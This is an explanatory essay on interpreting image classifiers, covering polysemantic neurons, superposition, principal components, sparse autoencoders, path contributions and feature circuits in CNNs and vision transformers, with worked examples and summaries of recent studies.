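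Polysemantic neurons can affect how the network labels a particular photograph, even if they matter little on average. Hernandez and colleagues found, as Mu and Andreas had, that these neurons make the network less robust. For example, if a cupcake activates a neuron that the network mainly uses for dogs, that neuron could push the label towards a breed of dog.

### More features than neurons

Superposition is one proposed explanation for why a network would mix dogs and cupcakes instead of representing them with separate neurons. It is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. They would then have to give features overlapping directions.

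Three features can share two neurons if the neurons can also output negative numbers, as they can before ReLU. Give the features directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, multiply the activations by its direction, add up the products and apply ReLU:

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
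| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the others read −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero. If two are present, they weaken each other, and all three cancel out. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely appear together. This is a reasonable assumption for image features, because most photographs contain few of the things a classifier can recognise. A layer with hundreds of neurons also has room for many directions that overlap much less than these.

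The evidence for superposition in image classifiers is mostly indirect. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) extracted feature directions from ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and measured how closely each aligned with a single neuron. They used the Hoyer index, which is 1 for a direction along a single neuron. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer of 512 neurons, a direction spread evenly over about 195 of them would score 0.40.

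Colin and colleagues take the lower score as a sign of greater superposition in ResNet-50. The score does show that the extracted directions involve many neurons, but directions can involve several neurons without outnumbering them, as the dog and cupcake directions do with their two neurons. Showing superposition would require finding more distinct features than neurons, and these directions came in sets of ten, which is too few to test that.

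### Principal components against neurons

If features are directions, a list could consist of directions. Principal component analysis is a long-established way to find some. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most over many images. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation among those at right angles to all the earlier components.

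Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared these components with neurons in AlexNet. By completeness they mean how much of the layer's behaviour an explanation covers, which is broader than the requirement that contributions add up to the score. They measured it in two ways:

1. They counted how many components or neurons it takes to account for a given share of the variance in the activations. In the first fully connected layer, 80% took 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons, about two thirds of the layer.
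2. They removed components or neurons one after another, starting with those that vary most, and recorded the loss of accuracy. In most layers, removing principal components did more damage.

No set of neurons can capture more variance than the same number of principal components, so the variance comparison shows how widely AlexNet spreads its variation over neurons, but not that the components are better explanations. The ablation result is stronger evidence because it concerns the network's output. But removing a component with more variance changes the activations more, so we should expect some extra damage.

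To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues made a row of images for each principal component and each neuron, showing what changes between its low and high ends. They showed 22 people this row and a shuffled copy and asked which one changed coherently. On average, people did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, especially in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones. People can recognise an orderly sequence without being able to name what changes, so the task shows only that they could see a gradual change.

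Principal components can also mix features. Suppose dogs and cupcakes vary equally and independently. The first component of the two-neuron layer is then $A + B$, which measures the total amount of dog and cupcake and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second is $A - B$, which measures whether there is more dog or more cupcake. Neither component is "dog" or "cupcake", because those two directions aren't at right angles.

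The same group's earlier study, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), suggests that this constraint caused principal component analysis to miss a feature. The study used artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, while independent component analysis, which doesn't require its directions to be at right angles, recovered all three. In the first layer of InceptionV1, independent component analysis found all seven features they expected, while principal component analysis missed two. The researchers identified the features by looking at generated pictures and warned that people tend to see what they expect.

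*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) goes further and calls it a major bottleneck that humans can't interpret the principal components. The AlexNet study shows that this is too strong as a general claim. But principal component analysis can't produce more components than there are neurons, so it can't separate features in superposition.

### Whether people recognise directions more easily

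Colin and colleagues found their directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations by adding up a few directions, using no negative numbers. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly and split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

People then saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine that activated it weakly. They had to decide which of two new images belonged with the strong ones, so guessing would give 50%. In the first experiment, they could often succeed by recognising a category. If all the strong images showed fish and the weak ones showed dogs, they could pick the fish without noticing that the neuron responded to scales. Later experiments reduced this problem by choosing weak images from the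 same or related categories:

| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, related categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, related categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. If people guessed whenever they didn't see the pattern, the middle row means they saw it in about 52% of trials for neurons and 70% for directions. The directions were easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no clear trend.

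Colin and colleagues used activation times gradient to estimate the directions' importance, since an easily recognised direction is of little use if it has little effect on the network's output. The directions were about as important as the neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG-16. The method found each direction by taking images that strongly activated one neuron and picking the most common pattern among them. The results therefore show that a neuron's top examples often contain a clearer pattern than the neuron itself represents. Colin and colleagues leave open whether directions learned from a whole layer would be as easy to recognise.

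### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to learn directions for a whole layer. The CODEC method trained one on contributions, but here the input is the layer's activations $a$. The autoencoder converts them into feature activations $f$ and then tries to rebuild the original activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W(a - u)\big) \qquad \hat{a} = u + \sum_j f_j\, v_j$$

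$W$ is a table of learned weights and $u$ a learned constant. Each $v_j$ is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1, and together these directions form the dictionary. The dictionary usually has more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few should be active at once. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

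The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises feature activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but usually larger errors. Some versions, called TopK, drop the second part and keep only the $K$ largest feature activations.

The clear dog's activations, (6, 3), show how the penalty favours useful directions. The autoencoder could rebuild them with one feature along the dog direction, at an activation of 6.7, or with two features that copy neurons A and B, at activations of 6 and 3. Both options have zero error, but the feature activations add up to 6.7 with the dog feature and 9 with the two copies, so the loss is lower with the dog feature.

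The same penalty can produce a worse explanation. For the dog beside the cupcake, with activations (6, 6), the activations of separate dog and cupcake features total 8.9, while a single "dog beside cupcake" feature would have an activation of only 8.5. If such photographs are common, the autoencoder may learn the merged feature.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, call this feature composition and describe two other known problems. In feature splitting, several features each represent part of one concept, as when "striped belly" becomes one feature for stripes and another for bellies. In feature absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. A "dog" feature might not activate on Dalmatians because a "Dalmatian" feature covers them, so a list for a photograph of a Dalmatian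 would lack "dog".

### Tests on vision models in 2025 and 2026

Chiaburu and colleagues trained autoencoders on three vision models: DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. To test whether the features had usable explanations, they split each image into a grid of 16 squares and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model read the captions and one feature's activations for five top examples and wrote an explanation. It then predicted activations from this explanation, as in the simulation test for neurons, on five other top examples and five random images. The scores are average correlations, and the ranges cover three models and three datasets:

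| Type of autoencoder | Features active | Variance rebuilt | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard, with a penalty | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, choosing each to account for what the earlier ones missed. It was the only type of autoencoder here that came close to describing an image with a few active features, and it generally had the highest explanation scores. A standard autoencoder with half its features active would produce a list far too long to read.

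The low scores may partly reflect poor captions. In a check with 16 people, the language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, but the check covered only 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The low scores also can't be compared with the 0.377 that linear explanations reached for ResNet-50 neurons, because that test used a random sample of images and a different method of predicting activations.

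Klotz and colleagues compared features with attributes that people had already labelled, such as a bird's breast pattern, instead of using written explanations. They trained autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 and matched each attribute with up to three features. These small groups matched better than single features, as expected if splitting is common. But all did much worse than a simple classifier trained on CLIP's output with the attribute labels. CLIP's output therefore contains information about the attributes that the autoencoders didn't isolate as features.

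A match could still come from something that merely accompanies the attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to change one attribute at a time, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. The features matched to "spotted" should then switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Their score subtracts the average change in the removed attribute's features from that in the added attribute's:

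$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

A perfect result is $1 - (-1) = 2$. With TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's output for bird photographs, matches improved as the dictionary grew up to 2,048 features, but the edit score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that fits the labels, but that feature may not respond to the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

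They also tested a popular monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. The score hardly changed when they replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one. Chiaburu and colleagues found that it didn't correlate with their explanation score. A good monosemanticity score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has one clear meaning.

### What rebuilding loses

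An autoencoder that rebuilds 90% of the variance could still lose what a decision depends on. In the two-neuron layer, rebuilding only $A + B$ would preserve exactly 90% of the variance, but no later layer could distinguish a dog from a cupcake. Checking whether this happens in a real classifier would require running the later layers on the rebuilt activations and comparing the margins. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) offers some evidence that useful information survives. It reports that features learned from DINOv2 performed competitively on images unlike those used in training.

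In the last layer before the logits, it is easy to calculate the effect of the lost part. If $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$ and $e = a - \hat{a}$ is the rebuilding error, the logit is

$$z_c = b_c + w_c \cdot u + \sum_j f_j\,(w_c \cdot v_j) + w_c \cdot e$$

Each dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. Each feature's contribution is calculated the same way as a neuron's, and the final term is the error's contribution. A list of features should include that term, because a large value means that the features don't account for the score.

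### Whether another training run finds the same features

A neuron changes only if the network does, but dictionary features also depend on the autoencoder's starting weights, training images and settings, so two people could explain the same layer with different features. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 that question the stability and robustness of these features, but did not compare training runs in their own work. Colin and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders partly because the results depend so much on training settings.

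Someone who publishes a list of features could check this by training a second autoencoder from different starting weights, then looking in its dictionary for a direction that nearly matches each listed feature. A feature that reappears is easier to trust as a property of the network, although two runs can make the same mistake, such as merging dogs and cupcakes in one feature.

### The case for single neurons

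Using single neurons requires no second model, so there is no reconstruction error, and neurons can be switched off directly. Some also have clear effects, like the snow and mountain neurons that mattered for "ski resort". Even in Colin and colleagues' study, people chose the right image for neurons more than three quarters of the time.

There is also evidence that neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes a test in which researchers rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing every neuron with a mixture of neurons. The mixtures matched fewer distinct concepts as the rotation increased, even though a network that undoes the rotation before the next layer produces exactly the same outputs. If neurons were arbitrary units, the mixtures should have been just as easy to interpret.

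One likely reason is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so training tends to align some features with single neurons. The result weakens the claim that reading single neurons is no better than reading random directions. It doesn't show that neurons are better than directions chosen to fit the activations, and the later studies suggest that they often aren't. A sensible list could keep the neurons whose explanations predict their activations well and replace the rest with dictionary features.

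### Objections that still apply to a list of features

A feature's activation, like a neuron's, does not measure how much it contributes to the decision. Suppose the last layer's weights for "pug" are 2 for neuron A and −1 for neuron B. For the dog beside the cupcake, the dog and cupcake features are both active at strength 2, so they tie for first place on the list. Per unit of strength, the dog direction adds $2 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 3$ to the "pug" logit, and the cupcake direction adds $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$. The dog feature therefore contributes 6 to the logit, and the cupcake feature contributes nothing.

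The features also need explanations, and explanations written from top examples can be wrong at moderate activations, as they can for neurons. The list still leaves out features whose absence contributed to the decision, and its length is still arbitrary. Its order is somewhat less arbitrary if all feature directions have length 1, because each feature's activation then measures how far it moves the layer's activations. But rescaling a neuron changes those distances, so they aren't a natural scale of importance.

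Ablating directions instead of single neurons can leave more realistic activations, if the directions are right. Removing the dog from the activations (6, 6) means subtracting twice its direction (2, 1). This leaves (2, 4), which a photograph of the cupcake alone would produce. Setting neuron A to zero leaves (0, 6), which no combination of dogs and cupcakes can produce. But if the autoencoder has merged the dog and cupcake into one feature, removing that feature deletes both, and the test can't show which of them the network used.

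## How features combine between layers

An activation list describes one layer, whether its entries are single neurons or directions. It doesn't show which earlier features made each entry fire, which later neurons used it, or how those neurons combined the entries. A later neuron may have fired only when two features were active together, it may have responded to either one, or one feature may have cancelled the other's effect.

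### The same list with different rules

Suppose two networks each have a neuron for red metal and a neuron for ladders. Their activations, $r$ and $l$, are 1 if the photograph shows the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The next layer computes the "fire engine" score from these two numbers. The first network requires both features (AND), and the second requires at least one (OR):

$$\text{AND: } \text{ReLU}(r + l - 1) \qquad \text{OR: } 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - r - l)$$

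| Photograph | Red metal | Ladders | Score with AND | Score with OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire engine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red sports car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| window cleaner's white van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| grey sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the fire engine, both networks have the same activation list and the same score. Nobody could infer from the list that the second network would also give a red sports car the full "fire engine" score.

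Listing contributions instead of activations doesn't distinguish the two networks either. With a baseline of zero, conductance assigns each feature 0.5 in both. As the two activations rise together from 0 to 1, the OR score rises only in the first half of the path and the AND score only in the second half, but conductance splits the increase equally between the features in both cases.

Ablation distinguishes the AND network from the OR network. Removing the ladders neuron lowers the AND score to 0, while the OR score stays at 1 because the red metal neuron is enough on its own. But 20 features that can each be present or absent form about a million combinations, and a rule could treat any of them differently.

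### A car detector that depends on position

Another way to find a rule is to read it from the weights between layers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for parts of InceptionV1 in *Zoom In*. They use the term "circuit" for a set of features and the weights that connect them.

One of their circuits produces a car detector, a neuron that looks for windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The same features in swapped positions inhibit it, as Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, point out. If every weight were +1 or −1, the neuron would respond like this:

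| Picture | Windows at top (+1) | Windows at bottom (−1) | Wheels at top (−1) | Wheels at bottom (+1) | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upright car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| upside-down car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| windows and wheels everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the features in the layer below by each map's maximum would give the list "windows, wheels" for all three pictures. Heat maps for the two entries would show where the windows and wheels are, but not whether their arrangement affects the network's output. A network that counted windows and wheels anywhere in the picture would produce the same list and heat maps for the upright car.

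The windows neuron can therefore raise or lower the car neuron's activation, depending on where it fires. This is because the weights between two channels form a small grid, with a separate weight for each relative position.

A second circuit in InceptionV1 recognises dog heads. Over three layers, one set of neurons responds to heads that face left and another to heads that face right, and each set inhibits the other. Later neurons then respond to a head in either direction. A list from one of the later layers might contain only "dog head", which would not show that the neurons for the two directions inhibit each other. This circuit surprised Olah and colleagues because the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout instead.

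The best evidence in *Zoom In* that people can correctly read a rule from the weights comes from curve detectors, simpler neurons in an earlier layer. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. They had not yet tested their account of the dog circuit by editing its weights.

Polysemantic neurons make this kind of reading much harder. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. For example, InceptionV1 has no pure car neuron in the layer after its car detector, and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. For a photograph of a car, "dog" could appear near the top of a list from that layer, even though the previous layer had a clear car detector.

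### The contribution of a single path

Reading weights shows how neurons can interact, but not how much each connection mattered for a particular photograph. Liu and colleagues measure this for whole paths. A path starts at one pixel, passes through one neuron in each layer and ends at one output score. If $a_0$ is the value of the pixel, $a_1$ to $a_{L-1}$ are the activations of the neurons on the path and $a_L$ is the score, the contribution of path $p$ is

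$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial a_L}{\partial a_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial a_2}{\partial a_1}\,\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial a_0}\,\frac{d a_0}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

As in integrated gradients, the photograph fades in from a baseline as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Each derivative $\partial a_{l+1} / \partial a_l$ measures how sensitive a neuron on the path is to the neuron just before it. At every step, the method multiplies these sensitivities together and by the change in the pixel's value, then adds the product to the total. If an odd number of the sensitivities are negative, raising the pixel's value lowers the score through that path at that step.

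Adding up all the paths through neuron $k$ gives its conductance, and adding up all the paths in the network gives the full change in the score:

$$\text{Cond}_k = \sum_{p \text{ through } k} C_p \qquad \sum_{p} C_p = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness therefore holds at every level, from single paths up to whole layers. CODEC, Melander and colleagues' method, uses the sums for each channel, so it can find channels that contribute together within a layer but not the paths through which they contribute. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on language models defined the same path quantity. They introduced the sums at every level and a faster way to find the strongest paths.

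### When contribution and ablation disagree

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small model that has two inputs, $a$ and $b$. A neuron $c$ computes their product, and the output is

$$d = a + b - c = a + b - ab$$

This is an OR for inputs of 0 or 1, but for inputs of 0 or 2, the output is high only if exactly one input is high. Each input reaches the output both directly and through the product.

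Take $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that $d = 1 + 2 - 2 = 1$, and use a baseline of zero. On the way from the baseline, $a$ equals $\alpha$ and $b$ equals $2\alpha$. The direct path from $a$ has a sensitivity of 1 throughout, so it contributes +1. On the path through the product, the output's sensitivity to $c$ is −1, and the sensitivity of $c$ to $a$ is the current value of $b$:

$$\int_0^1 (-1) \times 2\alpha \; d\alpha = -1$$

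The two paths cancel, so the total contribution of $a$ is 0, yet setting $a$ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2. In contrast, $b$ contributes the whole output of 1 ($+2$ directly and $-1$ through the product), but setting $b$ to 0 leaves the output at 1.

The reason is that the product matters more when both inputs are large. Contribution averages its effect over the whole way from the baseline, while ablation measures it only at the end. The same difference appears when one tests the paths separately, either by removing one path from the full model or by adding one path to a model in which all the others are switched off:

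| Path | Contribution | Effect when all other paths are on | Effect when all other paths are off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ directly | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| $a$ through the product | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| $b$ through the product | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| $b$ directly | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **−1** | **+3** |

Only the contributions add up to the output. Here, each contribution also equals the path's Shapley value, which is the average effect of switching that path on, taken over every order in which the paths can be switched on. This equality doesn't hold for networks in general.

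Contributions show how the score rose from the baseline to its present value, while removing $a$ shows what the score would be without it. An unqualified claim that $a$ "didn't matter" could be right about its contribution but wrong about the effect of removing it.

### An active neuron whose paths cancel

Liu and colleagues then looked for this kind of cancellation in a real classifier. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Neuron 13 in the first hidden layer was highly active on images of the digit 3 but hardly affected the score for "3". It would therefore appear in a list of the most active neurons but not in a list of the neurons that contribute most to that score.

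Such a small net effect could mean that the neuron's paths to the score are all weak, or that they are strong but cancel. Neuron 13 has 16,384 paths (128 × 128) through the second and third hidden layers to the score for "3", and their positive and negative contributions almost cancelled. The positive and negative totals were each about as large as in cases where the neuron had a strong net effect, such as raising the score for "9" or lowering the score for "8".

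To check this, they replaced the signal along groups of these paths with the signal from a black image. For both the positive and the negative paths, the effect of replacing the whole group closely matched its total contribution. The cancellation also appeared with grey, white and average images as baselines, so it doesn't depend on using a black image.

Neuron 13 is a hand-picked example, chosen partly because its activation was a poor guide to its contribution. Liu and colleagues therefore measured cancellation for every active neuron in the layer, across all 100 combinations of a digit and a score. They divided the total size of the positive and negative contributions by the size of the net effect. This ratio was roughly three times as large for paths as for a neuron's direct connections to the next layer, and two more networks trained from different starting weights gave nearly the same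 results. Splitting a sum into smaller parts can never reduce the total size of the parts, so the ratio could not have fallen, and only the size of the increase is informative. In other cases a small net effect came from weak paths rather than cancellation, so a near-zero contribution doesn't reveal which of the two caused it.

If a neuron's effects cancel, leaving it off the list is harmless when explaining the score on an unchanged image, but the neuron can still matter when the image changes. Suppose it contributes +5.0 through one later neuron and −5.0 through another, for a total of 0. If a small change to the image stops the second later neuron from activating, the score could rise by up to 5.0. Listing the two contributions separately, rather than only their total, makes this sensitivity visible.

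All these measurements are averages over many images of a digit, so the paths may balance less exactly, or differently, on any one image.

### Finding the strongest paths

The digit network has about 1.6 billion paths from pixels to each score, so nobody can list them all. Liu and colleagues find the strongest ones with a search that builds paths one neuron at a time:

1. For each unfinished path, calculate an upper limit on the size of the contribution that any completed version could have.
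2. Extend the unfinished path with the highest limit by one neuron in every possible way, and calculate the new limits.
3. When a finished path has a larger contribution than every remaining limit, output it as the next strongest.
4. Repeat until there are enough paths.

Suppose two unfinished paths have limits of 5.0 and 3.0. Extending the first gives two finished paths, with contributions of 4.0 and 1.0. The path with 4.0 must be the strongest, because no continuation of the second unfinished path can exceed 3.0. The search can therefore output it without examining those continuations.

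In a network with 12 hidden layers and about $10^{28}$ paths, this search found the 100,000 strongest paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. However, it is not guaranteed to stay fast in much deeper networks, and it can require too much memory in wide ones. It also works less well for paths between channels, because a channel contains many units and the limits become looser. Listing the strongest paths through ResNet-50, with a written explanation for every channel, would therefore require more than running this search on a larger network.

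A list of the important paths can also be too long for a person to read. In the digit network, less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, compared with nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths. But 0.1% of the network's 1.6 billion paths is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons, which a person can read.

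### Attention heads in a vision transformer

For ViT-B/16, Liu and colleagues grouped the paths by attention head. Attention heads pass information between image patches, and each transformer block has 12. Between two chosen blocks, a path can pass through a head in both, through a head in only one, or around the heads of both.

On 50 photographs of pill bottles, paths that ran through one head in the third block and one in the ninth contributed little overall to the "pill bottle" score, but they included positive and negative contributions that partly cancelled. Some patterns among these pairs of heads changed sign between photographs, so a pair could raise the score on one photograph and lower it on another. A rule found for a whole class therefore may not hold for every photograph in it.

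Three other classes gave similar results for the first and fifth blocks. But for the first and tenth blocks, nearly all of the "pill bottle" score came from paths that bypassed the heads in both blocks. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the patterns have a meaning people could name, so this is evidence that components cancel each other out, but not yet that features such as windows and wheels do.

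### Circuits made of named features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closer to connecting named features across layers. It trains a sparse autoencoder on every layer of a vision transformer, then works backwards from the class score. It first selects the last-layer features with the largest estimated effect on the score, then, in each earlier layer, the features with the largest estimated effect on those already chosen.

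For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit with three features per layer starts with the colour green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become more specific to round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that fires only for Granny Smiths combines colour and shape. Separate lists of the features in layers 3 and 9 would include "green" and "Granny Smith", but would not show how the network gets from one to the other.

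To find out how completely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* calculates

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is the class's logit minus the average logit of all classes. A circuit that preserves the whole score gets 100%. These are the averages over 1,500 ImageNet photographs and a range of circuit sizes:

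| Circuit made of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Circuits of features preserve much more of the score than circuits of neurons, which supports using directions in vision transformers. But the figures don't apply to a diagram with three features per layer, because they average over circuits of many sizes.

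A circuit can also preserve the score even if its connections are wrong. To test the connections, the same study removed a circuit's features from one layer and measured how much the activations of its later features fell. They fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The connections are therefore better than chance, but the later features kept nearly half their activation on average without the earlier ones.

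Even correct arrows between features don't fully show how the features combine. For example, arrows from "green" and "round" to "Granny Smith" don't show whether the "Granny Smith" feature activates only when both inputs are present or when either one is. One could find out by running the network on a red apple and a green box and recording that feature's activation.

### Circuits made of connections

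Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing Through Circuits* that lists of neurons show what a network encodes but not how the information travels. Their circuits consist of connections between components larger than neurons, such as attention heads and the small networks inside each block. To find the circuit for a class, they take 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly and use an image editor to replace the object in a copy of each with plausible background. They then test the connections one at a time by replacing each connection's signal with the one from the edited copy, and drop the connection if the class's logit changes little.

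On ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the chosen class. The best competing method needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. But accuracy on one class can't show that the circuit rejects other classes, since a model that labeled every picture a zebra would also be right about every zebra. Żukowska and colleagues found that combining two classes' circuits allowed the model to tell those classes apart, which is some evidence on this point.

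The editing also limits what the circuits can show. Because both versions have the same background, connections that carry only background information make no difference and drop out. A circuit for "freight car" would therefore leave out railway tracks in the background even if the model relied on them.

When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different photographs of the same class, the circuits had an IoU of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of equal size would share between 75% and 89% of their connections. The circuits probably differ partly because some connections carry the same information. The search can drop one of two such connections without any effect but must then keep the other, so the result depends on which one it drops. Żukowska and colleagues also attribute the differences to redundancy in the model and suggest thinking of a range of plausible circuits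 instead of a single correct one.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the same instability by keeping only components that would stay in the circuit under limited changes to the set of images. On ImageNet, its circuits reached an accuracy of 0.95 at about a third of the model's size, compared with 0.83 for a baseline method at 70% of the size and 0.78 for the full model. If all three figures come from the same images, the smaller circuit must have labelled at least 17% of them differently from the model. It may classify the chosen class better, but it is then a less exact account of how the original model decides, including how it makes mistakes.

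A photograph can also involve several circuits. *Granular Concept Circuits* builds one for each concept instead of one for the class. An older method that finds a single circuit per class did slightly better in the paper's ablation test, so separating the concepts may make the results slightly worse.

### Questions that a partial list can answer

One could argue that activation lists are enough because few people need the whole rule. For example, someone who suspects that a classifier relies on graffiti to recognise freight cars only needs to know whether a graffiti feature affects the score. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* supports this argument. It identified features for graffiti, containers and wheels that contribute to the "freight car" feature, using the circuit of a single photograph.

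The study then removed one misleading feature for each of seven classes, such as the graffiti feature for freight cars. The model became better at distinguishing photographs of the class from photographs that showed only the misleading feature. Its average AUC on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 points. A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached an AUC of 0.917, so removing one feature found from a single photograph achieved most of the improvement. But earlier work had identified the problem in these classes, and finding an unsuspected one would be harder.

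Żukowska and colleagues give a similar example with text written on images, which can make CLIP name the word instead of the object. They weakened the signal along a circuit for this error, without having to work out how CLIP recognises each object. This cut the success rate of large misleading words from 39.1% to 2.8%. They had chosen the strength of the intervention to achieve a reduction of about 90%, so the more informative result is that accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

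A partial list of features can be enough to find a suspicious one, check by ablation whether it affects the score, or reduce a known error. But it isn't enough to predict what the network would do if the fire engine had no ladder, or whether red metal alone would have produced the same label, because the photograph doesn't contain those combinations. Running the network on edited photographs is often the quickest way to find out.

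The neurons in the last layer before the logits combine only by addition, so a complete list of their contributions leaves out no AND or OR rules between them. But one of those neurons may fire only when red metal and ladders appear together. The list would then have a single entry for "fire engine", and the rule requiring both features would be in the earlier layers.
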